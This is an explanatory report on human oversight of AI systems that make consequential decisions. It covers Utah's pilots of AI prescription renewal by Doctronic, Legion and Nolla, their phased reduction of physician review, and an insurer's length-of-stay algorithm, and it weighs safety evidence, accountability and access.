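# AI systems that make life-changing decisions in healthcare, transport and policing: what is at stake and where human oversight fails

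## What makes a decision life-changing, and what human oversight can mean

People increasingly entrust AI systems with life-changing decisions, and with the control of self-driving cars and assistive-care robots, while keeping only limited oversight. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues made this observation in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (March 2026). They treat it as a problem for engineers, who have to build systems that respect human norms as well as complete a task. They support the claim about life-changing decisions with only two articles, from 2019 and 2021, which predate the AI agents now on the market. Systems already used in clinics, on streets and in police stations are a better test of the claim.

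An AI agent is software, with or without a robot body, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal someone has set. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, similarly defines agents in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* as systems that perceive their environment and act on it with some autonomy, using tools where necessary. Agents vary widely in their autonomy, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, sets out five levels. A system at the lowest level performs a single automated task. At the fourth, it performs every task under certain conditions, and a person keeps oversight for when those conditions fail. At the fifth, it works without oversight or control, but most agents do not operate this way.

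*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes an agent's capability, meaning how well it performs on tests, from its autonomy, meaning how far it acts without its user. A hospital can supervise an excellent system closely while a careless firm lets a mediocre one run alone. Researchers nonetheless now look for limited supervision in an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed products, includes only those that can make consequential decisions without continuous user input.

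A life-changing decision is one that can seriously affect someone's life, health, liberty or livelihood and is hard or impossible to undo. A bank that wrongly freezes an account for an afternoon may cause real trouble, but it can unfreeze the account, whereas a fatal dose of a drug cannot be reversed. Some decisions seem reversible but are much less so for the person concerned. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) gives the example of a system that picks out people for arrest and search. Officers may release a suspect after looking at the case, but by then the harm has happened.

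A normative requirement states what a system must or must not do because of a social, legal, ethical or cultural norm, rather than because of its task. For a care robot, bringing the ingredients for a meal is part of the task, but asking the user before calling a human operator is a normative requirement, because the robot could make the call without asking. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, show how much more specific such requirements are than the principles behind them. In their example from adult care, no programmer can implement dignity directly, but a robot can address a retired professor by her title, leave doors open so that she can move about, and let her make her own tea if she prefers. Requirements can also conflict. Preventing harm may mean overriding what a person wants, and improving accuracy may reduce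 fairness. Calinescu and colleagues propose a method for deriving such rules and finding the conflicts before anyone deploys the system.

### Systems that act and systems that advise

A driverless car brakes or fails to brake without a person approving the decision. Facial recognition software returns a name or a list of candidates, and a detective then decides whether to seek a warrant, so the software's output changes somebody's life only if a person acts on it. Most police systems seem to advise people in this way, though this is based on known cases and not on a count.

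The line between a system that advises and one that decides is less firm in practice than on paper. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on whether to charge a suspect or send them to a rehabilitation programme, but according to EDPS they frequently followed the score. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation", because a human signs off on a decision that the system's output has in effect already settled. EDPS concludes that wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated on its own and supervise it accordingly.

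That is a sensible precaution, but the distinction still matters. A court can ask an officer why he believed the score and what else he looked at. Nobody made a comparable judgement in the second before a driverless car failed to brake, so an inquiry has to examine the decisions of the people who designed, tested and released the car.

### What medicine, roads, policing and home care each require

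Patients depend on other people's knowledge. Someone with chest pain goes to a clinic because he cannot tell whether the pain is dangerous, and for the same reason he cannot tell whether the advice he gets is good. For example, a British National Health Service practice offered its patients Babylon Health's symptom checker. EDPS recounts that the health-care regulator raised concerns in 2018 about cases in which the software had missed serious conditions, including heart attacks. Two requirements in medicine protect patients who depend on others in this way. The duty of care is the obligation to look after a patient's interests with reasonable skill, and consent requires that the patient understand what she is agreeing to. Being right on average is not enough for a system to meet either requirement.

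Much of the risk from driverless cars falls on people who never accepted it. A passenger in a driverless taxi chose to get in, but a cyclist in the next lane can avoid the risk only by staying off the road. Human drivers also impose risks on strangers, so the objection to driverless cars concerns how much risk they impose, and whether a manufacturer may protect its customers by putting people outside the car in more danger.

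Policing differs because the state uses force. A suspect cannot choose another police force the way a patient who distrusts a clinic can often find another clinic. The state therefore owes suspects reasons, the same treatment as others in their position, and a way to contest what it does. EDPS asks that explanations be good enough for affected people to understand, review and challenge an automated decision. They can do this only if they know about the system, which EDPS notes is not always the case.

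Someone who signs a consent form for a home care robot may later be unable to object to what it does. The robot works close to its user, in private rooms, and often the user's memory or mobility is failing. If a bad fall leaves her unconscious, a robot that needs her agreement before calling for help would wait too long.

| | Who bears the harm | Did they consent? | Can anyone undo it? | What people are owed besides accuracy |
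|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The patient | Usually, if they understood | Sometimes; rarely after a missed emergency | Care, informed consent |
| Road | Passengers and strangers | Passengers did, strangers did not | Not death or lasting injury | A fair division of risk |
| Policing | The suspect, or a victim whom police fail to protect | No | Release ends custody but does not erase it | Reasons, equal treatment, a way to contest |
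| Home care | The person at home | Perhaps at the start, not always later | Often not, if help comes late | Respect for wishes, privacy, help when they cannot ask |

### Forms of oversight, from most to least

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person check, correct or stop what an AI system does. The EDPS concentrates on oversight during operation, when someone can still step in before an output takes effect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also includes reversing a faulty decision or adjusting the system afterwards. This wider view is more useful here because much supervision happens after an output has taken effect.

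*Prior review*, in which a person approves each output before it takes effect, gives people the most control. It also takes the most time, because someone must look at the underlying evidence in every case and not only at the machine's conclusion. Organisations do not always allow that time. EDPS notes that moderators on social media platforms have only seconds to assess posts that an automated filter has flagged. A reviewer who sees a high risk score first also tends to notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about the case for a while before they decide partly counters this effect, although they then like the system less.

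In some designs, a person reviews only the doubtful cases before a decision takes effect. One method, conformal prediction, produces a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the correct one. If the set holds a single answer, it takes effect automatically; if it holds several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people decided more accurately when the system restricted their choice in this way. But with the probability set at 95 per cent, up to one set in twenty may still lack the correct answer, and when such a set holds only one answer, nobody checks it before it takes effect.

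*The power to intervene* is weaker. The system acts by default and a person watches, ready to stop it. That person needs a control that works, live information about what the system is doing, and above all attention, which is hard to sustain when almost nothing goes wrong. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator also can't count on a warning, because a system may have no way to detect that conditions exceed its design. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on its Autopilot driver-assistance system failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal.

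In *after-the-fact review of everything*, a person checks every output after it has taken effect, without time pressure and sometimes knowing how the case turned out. The reviewer needs complete records and the authority to reverse the decision and change the system that produced it. This kind of review suits harms that develop slowly. If the harm is immediate and permanent, it can only protect people in later cases.

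*Sampling* requires even less work. If a share *e* of outputs is wrong, a random sample of *n* outputs contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If one output in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 100 has roughly a 10 per cent chance of containing an error. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes a sample of about 3,000, and the reviewer must still recognise any error in it. Sampling can therefore reveal common faults but is a poor way to find rare ones, even when they are grave.

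With *no oversight* at all, correction depends on complaints, and so on people noticing that something went wrong and knowing whom to tell.

In a later checklist, EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and fail-safe oversight when processing puts people's rights at high risk, and says lower risks may justify something lighter. However, the order from prior review down to no review ranks forms of oversight by how much opportunity they give a person to catch errors. A person who studies a sample carefully may well catch more errors than one who approves a thousand outputs a day.

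The person overseeing a decision always needs time, information, skill and authority. Any of these can be missing. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In the Basque Country, police and judges who used a risk score for partner violence reportedly often lacked the training to interpret it.

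Sterz and colleagues arrange the requirements somewhat differently. They consider an overseer effective if she has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she can decide and follow through) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). They do not list skill separately because it helps an overseer meet these conditions. The fourth condition is easy to overlook. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, while management set targets for volume. In the EDPS's reading, staff had the power and understanding to stop wrong notices, but the targets shifted their intentions away from doing so.

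Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three of these conditions also make a person morally responsible. If they are right, it is unfair to blame an overseer for a system's errors when she cannot influence the system or cannot know what it is doing, even if her job description makes her responsible for them. The organisation that gave her the role may be to blame instead. When no one can fairly be blamed, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

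### Automation bias

Even an overseer with enough time and full authority may go along with a wrong output because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. Following a machine is not a mistake in itself. A detective can reasonably accept a face match after checking where the suspect was that day, but accepting it despite proof that the suspect was in another city shows automation bias.

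Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of automation bias, in which people use a system's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". When a system has been right for months, it is rational to spend one's attention on something else, and a long run without bad consequences teaches people to check less, so laziness is only a small part of the explanation. The bias is therefore most likely with reliable systems, which organisations are also most willing to trust with serious decisions. Generative AI may be spreading the habit. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the international expert report of that name, mentions initial findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking and promotes automation bias. People also make the opposite error and overrule correct outputs. Experiments have measured both errors, and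 the results depend heavily on the task.

### Whether high stakes call for a human decision

Many lawyers, doctors and international bodies hold that the graver a decision, the stronger the case for leaving it to a person. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh and perhaps never will be. They add that automation changes the question, because it favours what can be quantified. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, as summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, states that as a rule people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems.

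The medical profession takes a similar position, though its strictness varies. The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025) wants AI to strengthen the physician's judgement, not replace it, but accepts that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently, provided that humans remain accountable. Naczelna Izba Lekarska (2025), the Polish chamber of physicians, reports the same statement as requiring that the final clinical decision always belong to the doctor. That rule is stricter, because it would forbid a system from renewing a routine prescription by itself, which the WMA's rule might allow.

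The opposing view starts from error rates. If doctors make three fatal errors in every 100,000 decisions of some kind and a machine makes two, a rule that reserves those decisions for doctors would result in a hundred more deaths over ten million decisions. The people who die are harder to identify than those a machine would have killed, but they are just as real, and on this view a preference for human judgement does not justify their deaths. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has examined the possible grounds for a right to a human decision and found each inadequate. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his alternative as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

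Huq, writing in Psyche, is also sceptical of human appeals as a remedy. He imagines a grading system in which mainly wealthy parents object to low marks that their children deserved. If fallible human reviewers grant these appeals, the total number of wrong marks goes up. He would rather have reviewers examine how the tool performs overall and whether it can improve.

Each side's argument has weaknesses. Solove and Matsumi themselves say that humans often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. This considerably weakens the case for the popular compromise in which a machine decides and a human signs, but does little to weaken the case for a doctor who examines the patient and decides for herself. Sterz and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether a person and a machine together outperform either alone. The argument from error rates depends on rates from the conditions in which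 people will really use the system, and those are often missing when the decision to deploy is due. It must also account for how many people a system can affect. One doctor's bad habit reaches her own patients, whereas Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* that autonomous agents can produce effects at scale.

People also disagree about whether accuracy is all they can demand of these systems, and better data would not settle this. On the road, where the harm is mainly deaths and injuries, a lower crash rate matters a great deal. But a man the police arrest by mistake can ask for reasons and a hearing, however rare such mistakes are.

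## AI that renews and writes prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system would renew prescriptions for some of its residents. The system comes from Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a video-consultation service. Becker's Hospital Review, in *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, called it the first known American programme to rely solely on AI for renewals. Utah has since added pilots with Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric medicines, and Nolla Health, whose software writes new prescriptions for acne. In all three pilots, doctors at first approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. Later they check prescriptions after they have gone out, and eventually they check only a sample.

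Renewing a prescription is seldom a life-changing decision. Another month of hay fever tablets she no longer needs will probably do a patient no harm. But Doctronic's list also includes blood thinners. A patient can die if she keeps taking one while an ulcer bleeds, or have a stroke if her supply runs out.

### How the state suspends its own rules

Utah law allows only licensed people to prescribe, and the pilots do not change that law. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can work with a profession's regulator to relax a rule for one company for a limited time. Utah calls this regulatory mitigation. The office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it mainly wants evidence on whether the rule needs updating.

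The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, the state's Division of Professional Licensing will take no action against Doctronic for using software to authorise prescription renewals, provided the company follows the agreed procedure. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

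The division's promise also protects the licensed doctor, employed by Doctronic, whose name appears on each renewal. The division will not discipline that doctor for unprofessional conduct if she only relied on the AI and let her name be used on the renewal, without dealing with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue.

### One renewal from start to finish

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has taken lisinopril for high blood pressure for years and has no refills left. She opens a free Doctronic account and acknowledges a notice that she is dealing with an AI. An outside firm verifies her identity, partly to prevent people from using multiple accounts to get extra medication. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers.

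Next the software checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If her doctor has since changed the dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah. Otherwise the software asks how she takes the drug, what it is for, whether it works and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about her other medicines and supplements, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests.

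If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the software sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her chosen pharmacy. It transfers her to a doctor if her answers conflict, the case is complex or something suggests a complication. It can't change her dose or start her on a new drug. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system, can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. After a limited number of renewals she has to see a clinician. In the first phase of the pilot, a doctor reviews the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Becker's Hospital Review put the price at $4.

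Much depends on her answers, because Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed but doesn't reliably show blood tests or a hospital's advice to stop a drug. If her kidneys have got worse without her knowing, her answers and the pharmacy record may both fail to show it.

### The drugs each company may handle

Doctronic began with about 190 drugs, including statins, blood pressure tablets, inhalers, thyroid hormone, antidepressants and contraceptives. The list leaves out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also leaves out drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

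That last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, although the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to prescribing it. The list also includes the diuretic chlorthalidone, for which the memorandum calls for Doctronic to have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

Legion's list is much narrower. According to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, it includes only maintenance psychiatric medicines, such as the common antidepressants known as SSRIs, and excludes benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. The software must hand a patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, a severe side effect or pregnancy.

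Nolla's software treats a milder illness, acne, but decides more, because it both assesses the condition and chooses the treatment. Patients photograph their faces and answer medical questions, and the software scores the acne and picks from eight creams and gels, as HealthDay reported in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). It is not allowed to treat minors, pregnant women or severe cases, or to prescribe anything taken by mouth.

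### How the doctors' checks recede

| | Doctors check before release | Doctors check every case after release | Doctors check a sample | Agreement needed to advance | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients; since changed to 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals a month | No figure in the original agreement | Phase one in August 2026 |
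| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% | No stage in the state's summary |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed hard stop | First stage, from 5 October 2026 |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the software to refer the patient to a doctor. Accounts of the schedules differ. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser says the second stage would cover about 500 patients, while HealthDay reports 400. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10 per cent of cases in Doctronic's second phase, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the 1,000 patients in that phase.

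The original rule for Doctronic set the threshold at 250 patients overall. With about 190 drugs on the list, doctors would have seen little more than one case per drug before the software began sending renewals by itself. The revised rule requires 250 prescriptions per group, and the office must also approve each group's move to the second phase. The company's first term ran to October 2026, and the office says in its published answers that it still has to decide on any continuation.

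Only Doctronic has a record long enough to discuss. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When the software and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic graded the risk to the patient as minor to moderate. Outside testers who attacked the system found vulnerabilities, though the office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely.

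The state published five months of results in May. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They considered 69 per cent of the transfers appropriate and the rest too cautious. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the office welcomed the caution and said it was in no rush to reduce it.

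Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements, on a small number of cases. The state has since begun an independent review.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose doctors check *n* renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit for *p* at the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

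After 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate could therefore be about 1.2 per cent, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals. After 1,250 such cases, the number Doctronic and Legion originally planned to check in full, the upper limit falls to 0.24 per cent. A service that then issued 10,000 renewals a month could still be making 24 serious errors a month. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,250 cases are too few to establish that.

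These limits also depend on doctors recognising every error and on later patients resembling the earlier ones. There is even less evidence for any single drug. If a medication group contains 20 drugs used equally often, 250 cases include only about 12 for each drug. Even if none of those 12 cases contained an error, the drug's true error rate could be above 20 per cent.

In the final stage, a doctor is even less likely to see a rare error. If one of each month's 1,000 renewals is harmful and she examines a random 100, she has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. Over a year, she has a 72 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 12 harmful renewals, but she will probably miss about 11 of them. If she examines only 5 per cent of renewals, the lower end of Doctronic's range, her chance of seeing at least one in a year falls to 46 per cent.

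Besides sampling, errors can be found when pharmacists object or patients complain. Nolla must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. These channels work best when harm is quick and obvious. A patient whose kidney function declines slowly may never complain about a renewal.

### Why agreement with doctors is a poor measure of safety

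The pilots mostly measure how often doctors agree with the software. But a doctor and a program can both be wrong about the same patient, especially when the doctor relies on a history the program collected. In the Utah results, "agreed" meant that renewal seemed appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. Doctors may also be inclined to accept the software's answer. When they do disagree with it, the disagreement may be about something trivial.

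A single agreement rate also does not show what kind of mistake the software makes. The first reviewing doctor agreed with the software in about 85 per cent of all Doctronic cases (0.72 × 0.91 for renewals plus 0.28 × 0.69 for transfers). Many of the disagreements were over transfers that the doctor thought unnecessary, which delayed the patient somewhat. The 9 per cent of recommended renewals that doctors wanted to hold back are more worrying, because in a later phase the software would have sent them to the pharmacy.

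Fierce Healthcare also gives a higher figure, 97 per cent. A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and the 97 per cent counts every recommended renewal that at least one of them found appropriate. Reviewing only the disputed cases can raise the rate but not lower it. On these figures, the second doctor approved about two-thirds of the disputed renewals, and neither doctor was satisfied with 3 per cent of all recommended renewals. Because doctors differ in their judgements, a fair measure of the software probably lies between 91 and 97 per cent. Both figures are below the 98 per cent that Utah asks of Legion.

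Before the pilot, Doctronic relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which its system's treatment plan "aligned" with the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study.

The figure is weak evidence about renewals, because urgent-care patients come with a new complaint. A patient who wants a renewal has usually had the illness for years, and the doctor has to ask whether anything has changed that makes the drug unsafe. The measure of alignment also seems coarse. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 per cent of cases, so they disagreed about the illness in about 95 of the 500, yet their plans failed to align in just four. This can happen when different illnesses call for the same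 treatment, such as rest and fluids, but alignment is then easy to achieve. The pilot's figure of 91 per cent is lower, and it comes from the task the software now performs.

Showing that the AI is safe would require other evidence, such as how many patients had a bleed, a fall or a hospital admission after an AI renewal, compared with similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs. No published result from the pilot comes close to supporting Oskowitz's claim to Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

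### The dispute with the Medical Licensing Board

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licences, asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one, patients may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

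The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The Russian news site The Insider, in *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, summarises an Associated Press account that puts the signing in March, but the letter and the reply both give 20 April.

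The state's response addresses the immediate danger. It does less to address the board's objection to AI renewals as such, since the pilot is meant to find out whether doctors can stop reviewing each one. The board asked for a pause while doctors were still doing those reviews, which is also when the plan is easiest to change.

Two medical journals published analyses that spring. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford examined the contract for JAMA Health Forum. According to TechTarget, her concerns include that the contract leaves Doctronic's accountability for injured patients unclear, and that once people have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it considerably with less scrutiny than it first received. Sara Gerke and colleagues wrote about the pilot in the New England Journal of Medicine. The consumer group Public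 Citizen cited both articles in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) for the concern that human review becomes episodic when doctors check only the first cases.

The companies' plans give some support to Mello's worry about gradual expansion. Pavelle hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once the system has proved safe. Nolla's medical adviser would like to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. The state has to approve additions to Doctronic's list, so the list can't grow without its knowledge, but it may not examine later additions as closely as the first.

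The May memorandum addressed a more specific complaint, that the software works without the patient's full health record. The office could require Doctronic to retrieve the record, or the patient to accept a free video appointment, before any renewal. It could have Doctronic recommend one or the other and ask patients who declined both for a reason. It could also change nothing. The office chose the recommendation, reasoning that a strict requirement would shut out people with no regular doctor and that the list already left out the drugs for which records matter most.

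The memorandum acknowledges that long-term records are most useful in chronic illness, which is what Doctronic handles. Its claim that a record adds only a modest amount of safety also conflicts with the office's own proposals. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the office proposed current laboratory values on file, questions about bleeding before each refill and regular visits to a doctor. If those drugs need such checks, a record adds more than a modest amount of safety for the people who take them. Like the reply to the board, the memorandum counts the first-phase review by doctors as a safeguard, although the pilot is designed to remove it.

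### The case from access and missed medication

The strongest reason for the pilots is that running out of medicine harms people. The memorandum cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. About 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a new patient can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Software that is available at midnight and in several languages could clearly help some of these people.

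The office also questions the standard critics use to judge the AI. The board describes a careful reassessment at every renewal, which doctors ought to do but a patient's own clinic may not. In many practices, the office says, a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation. The office acknowledges, though, that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited.

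The strength of the access argument depends on who uses the service. Suppose AI renewal causes one extra serious harm per 1,000 users, and 50 of those users would otherwise have gone without their medicine. The service then prevents more serious harm than it causes if more than one in 50 of them would have been seriously harmed by going without. If only five would have gone without, more than one in five would have to have been seriously harmed. Deaths from missed medication are therefore a much weaker justification for a service that mostly saves time for people who already have a doctor.

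Nobody yet knows which of these is closer to the truth in Utah. The 125,000 deaths include people who stop taking a drug because they dislike it or can't afford it. Pavelle attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription, and he counts cost among the difficulties. The office said in its three-month status report that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. That order is sensible for safety, but the state will have to judge the first withdrawals of human review with little idea of what patients gain from them.

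### What the state changed

The office's published answers list two changes to Doctronic's contract. One is the count of 250 prescriptions per medication group. The other is the removal of butalbital, an ingredient in headache medicine, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The answers do not list the proposed condition on health records or the extra checks for blood thinners, though Doctronic may have adopted them without changing its contract.

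Later applicants face a tougher review. The Medical Licensing Board now has a working group that sees proposals, and evaluators from outside the state and the company will vet new ones. Nolla met the board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions. Two doctors must approve each of its first prescriptions. Nolla's products are mostly low-risk, so the company whose mistakes are likely to matter least faces the stricter checks. The checks are stricter partly because Nolla's software starts treatment, while Doctronic's continues treatment that a doctor began.

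### Whether software can hold a prescriber's authority

A licence to prescribe allows a doctor to do something the law forbids to others, and it makes her answerable for how she does it, since she can lose the licence. Utah has separated the permission from the accountability by letting software authorise renewals while a doctor's name and professional identifier go on the prescription.

The office says that licensed professionals are responsible for what the tool does and that their licensing standards have not changed. The standards are the same, but the Doctronic agreement changes how they are enforced by shielding the named doctor from discipline when she merely relies on the AI. There is a fair reason for the shield. Once Doctronic reaches sampling, at least nine in ten renewals will go out without a doctor examining them, and under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, a doctor is not morally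 responsible for a decision she neither knows about nor has a chance to change. But the pharmacist and the patient then learn very little from her name on the prescription.

That leaves the company, Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance that covers its AI. The agreement also preserves patients' legal remedies. But when the office read Doctronic's terms of service in the spring, they denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the denial of liability and lifting the cap for AI renewals. It now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. An injured patient may therefore get compensation, but she would have to show that the renewal was negligent, and it is unsettled what standard of care a court should apply to a program.

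Federal law is unsettled too. In January, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, declined to comment and said the matter was outside its authority. By July, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, although state and federal law technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, said the products may be devices "that are purporting to practice medicine". States license the practice of medicine and the FDA regulates devices, so a device that practices medicine can fall under both, even if only one regulates it in practice.

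One can reasonably argue that the software needs only a little authority to renew prescriptions, because a doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, and the software extends that decision for at most 90 days at a time. The argument weakens with each renewal, as more time passes since the doctor's decision, so the limit on consecutive renewals is important.

It fails altogether for Nolla, because no doctor has chosen the treatment. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told the Los Angeles Times that each prescription will still bear a clinician's name, even when no person wrote it. He defends the arrangement by pointing to the low risk of the creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. That is a good defence of this pilot, but it would not apply to stronger drugs.

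Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued in Health Affairs for licensing AI itself, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho are preparing bills along those lines. Such a licence would at least apply to the system that made the decision. A regulator could stop the software for every patient at once by revoking it, whereas revoking the licence of the doctor named on the prescription would leave the same software running under another doctor's name.

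## Insurers' algorithms that decide when treatment stops

Utah's pilots let software give patients medicine. American insurers also use software when deciding whether to pay for care, and a mistake can leave a patient without treatment she needs.

Most American health plans pay only for care that the insurer accepts as medically necessary. Under prior authorisation, a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before it starts. In a continued-stay review, the insurer decides how much longer to pay for a patient who is already in a facility. Insurers also refuse claims after treatment, which can leave the patient with the bill.

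A woman recovering from a broken hip in a nursing facility can stay after her insurer refuses to keep paying, but only at her own expense. The health-policy organisation KFF cites an average Medicare payment of $16,000 for such a stay in 2023. If she can't afford to stay, she goes home, even if her doctor advises against it. She can appeal, but winning months later won't make up for the physiotherapy she missed.

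Much of the dispute concerns Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. Medicare is the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The government pays the plans a largely fixed amount per member, so they save money whenever they refuse care. Some refusals are legitimate, since Congress wanted private plans to cut unnecessary treatment.

### A prediction used as a target

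nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which manages such care for insurers and which a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020. The software compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days she should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers.

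An estimate like this helps a family plan for a patient's return home, but it is a poor reason to stop paying on a particular day, because patients with the same fracture recover at different speeds. If the estimate is close to the median, about half of similar patients stayed longer. Past stays depended partly on what insurers would pay for, so they are an imperfect guide to what patients needed.

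Internal documents reportedly show that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, staff had a margin of about five hours on a predicted stay of 20 days. If it applied to an average, they could keep one patient longer only by sending others home sooner.

UnitedHealth Group says that people make the decisions. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers call nH Predict a "care support tool". According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, may approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all doctors, who review each patient's clinical information.

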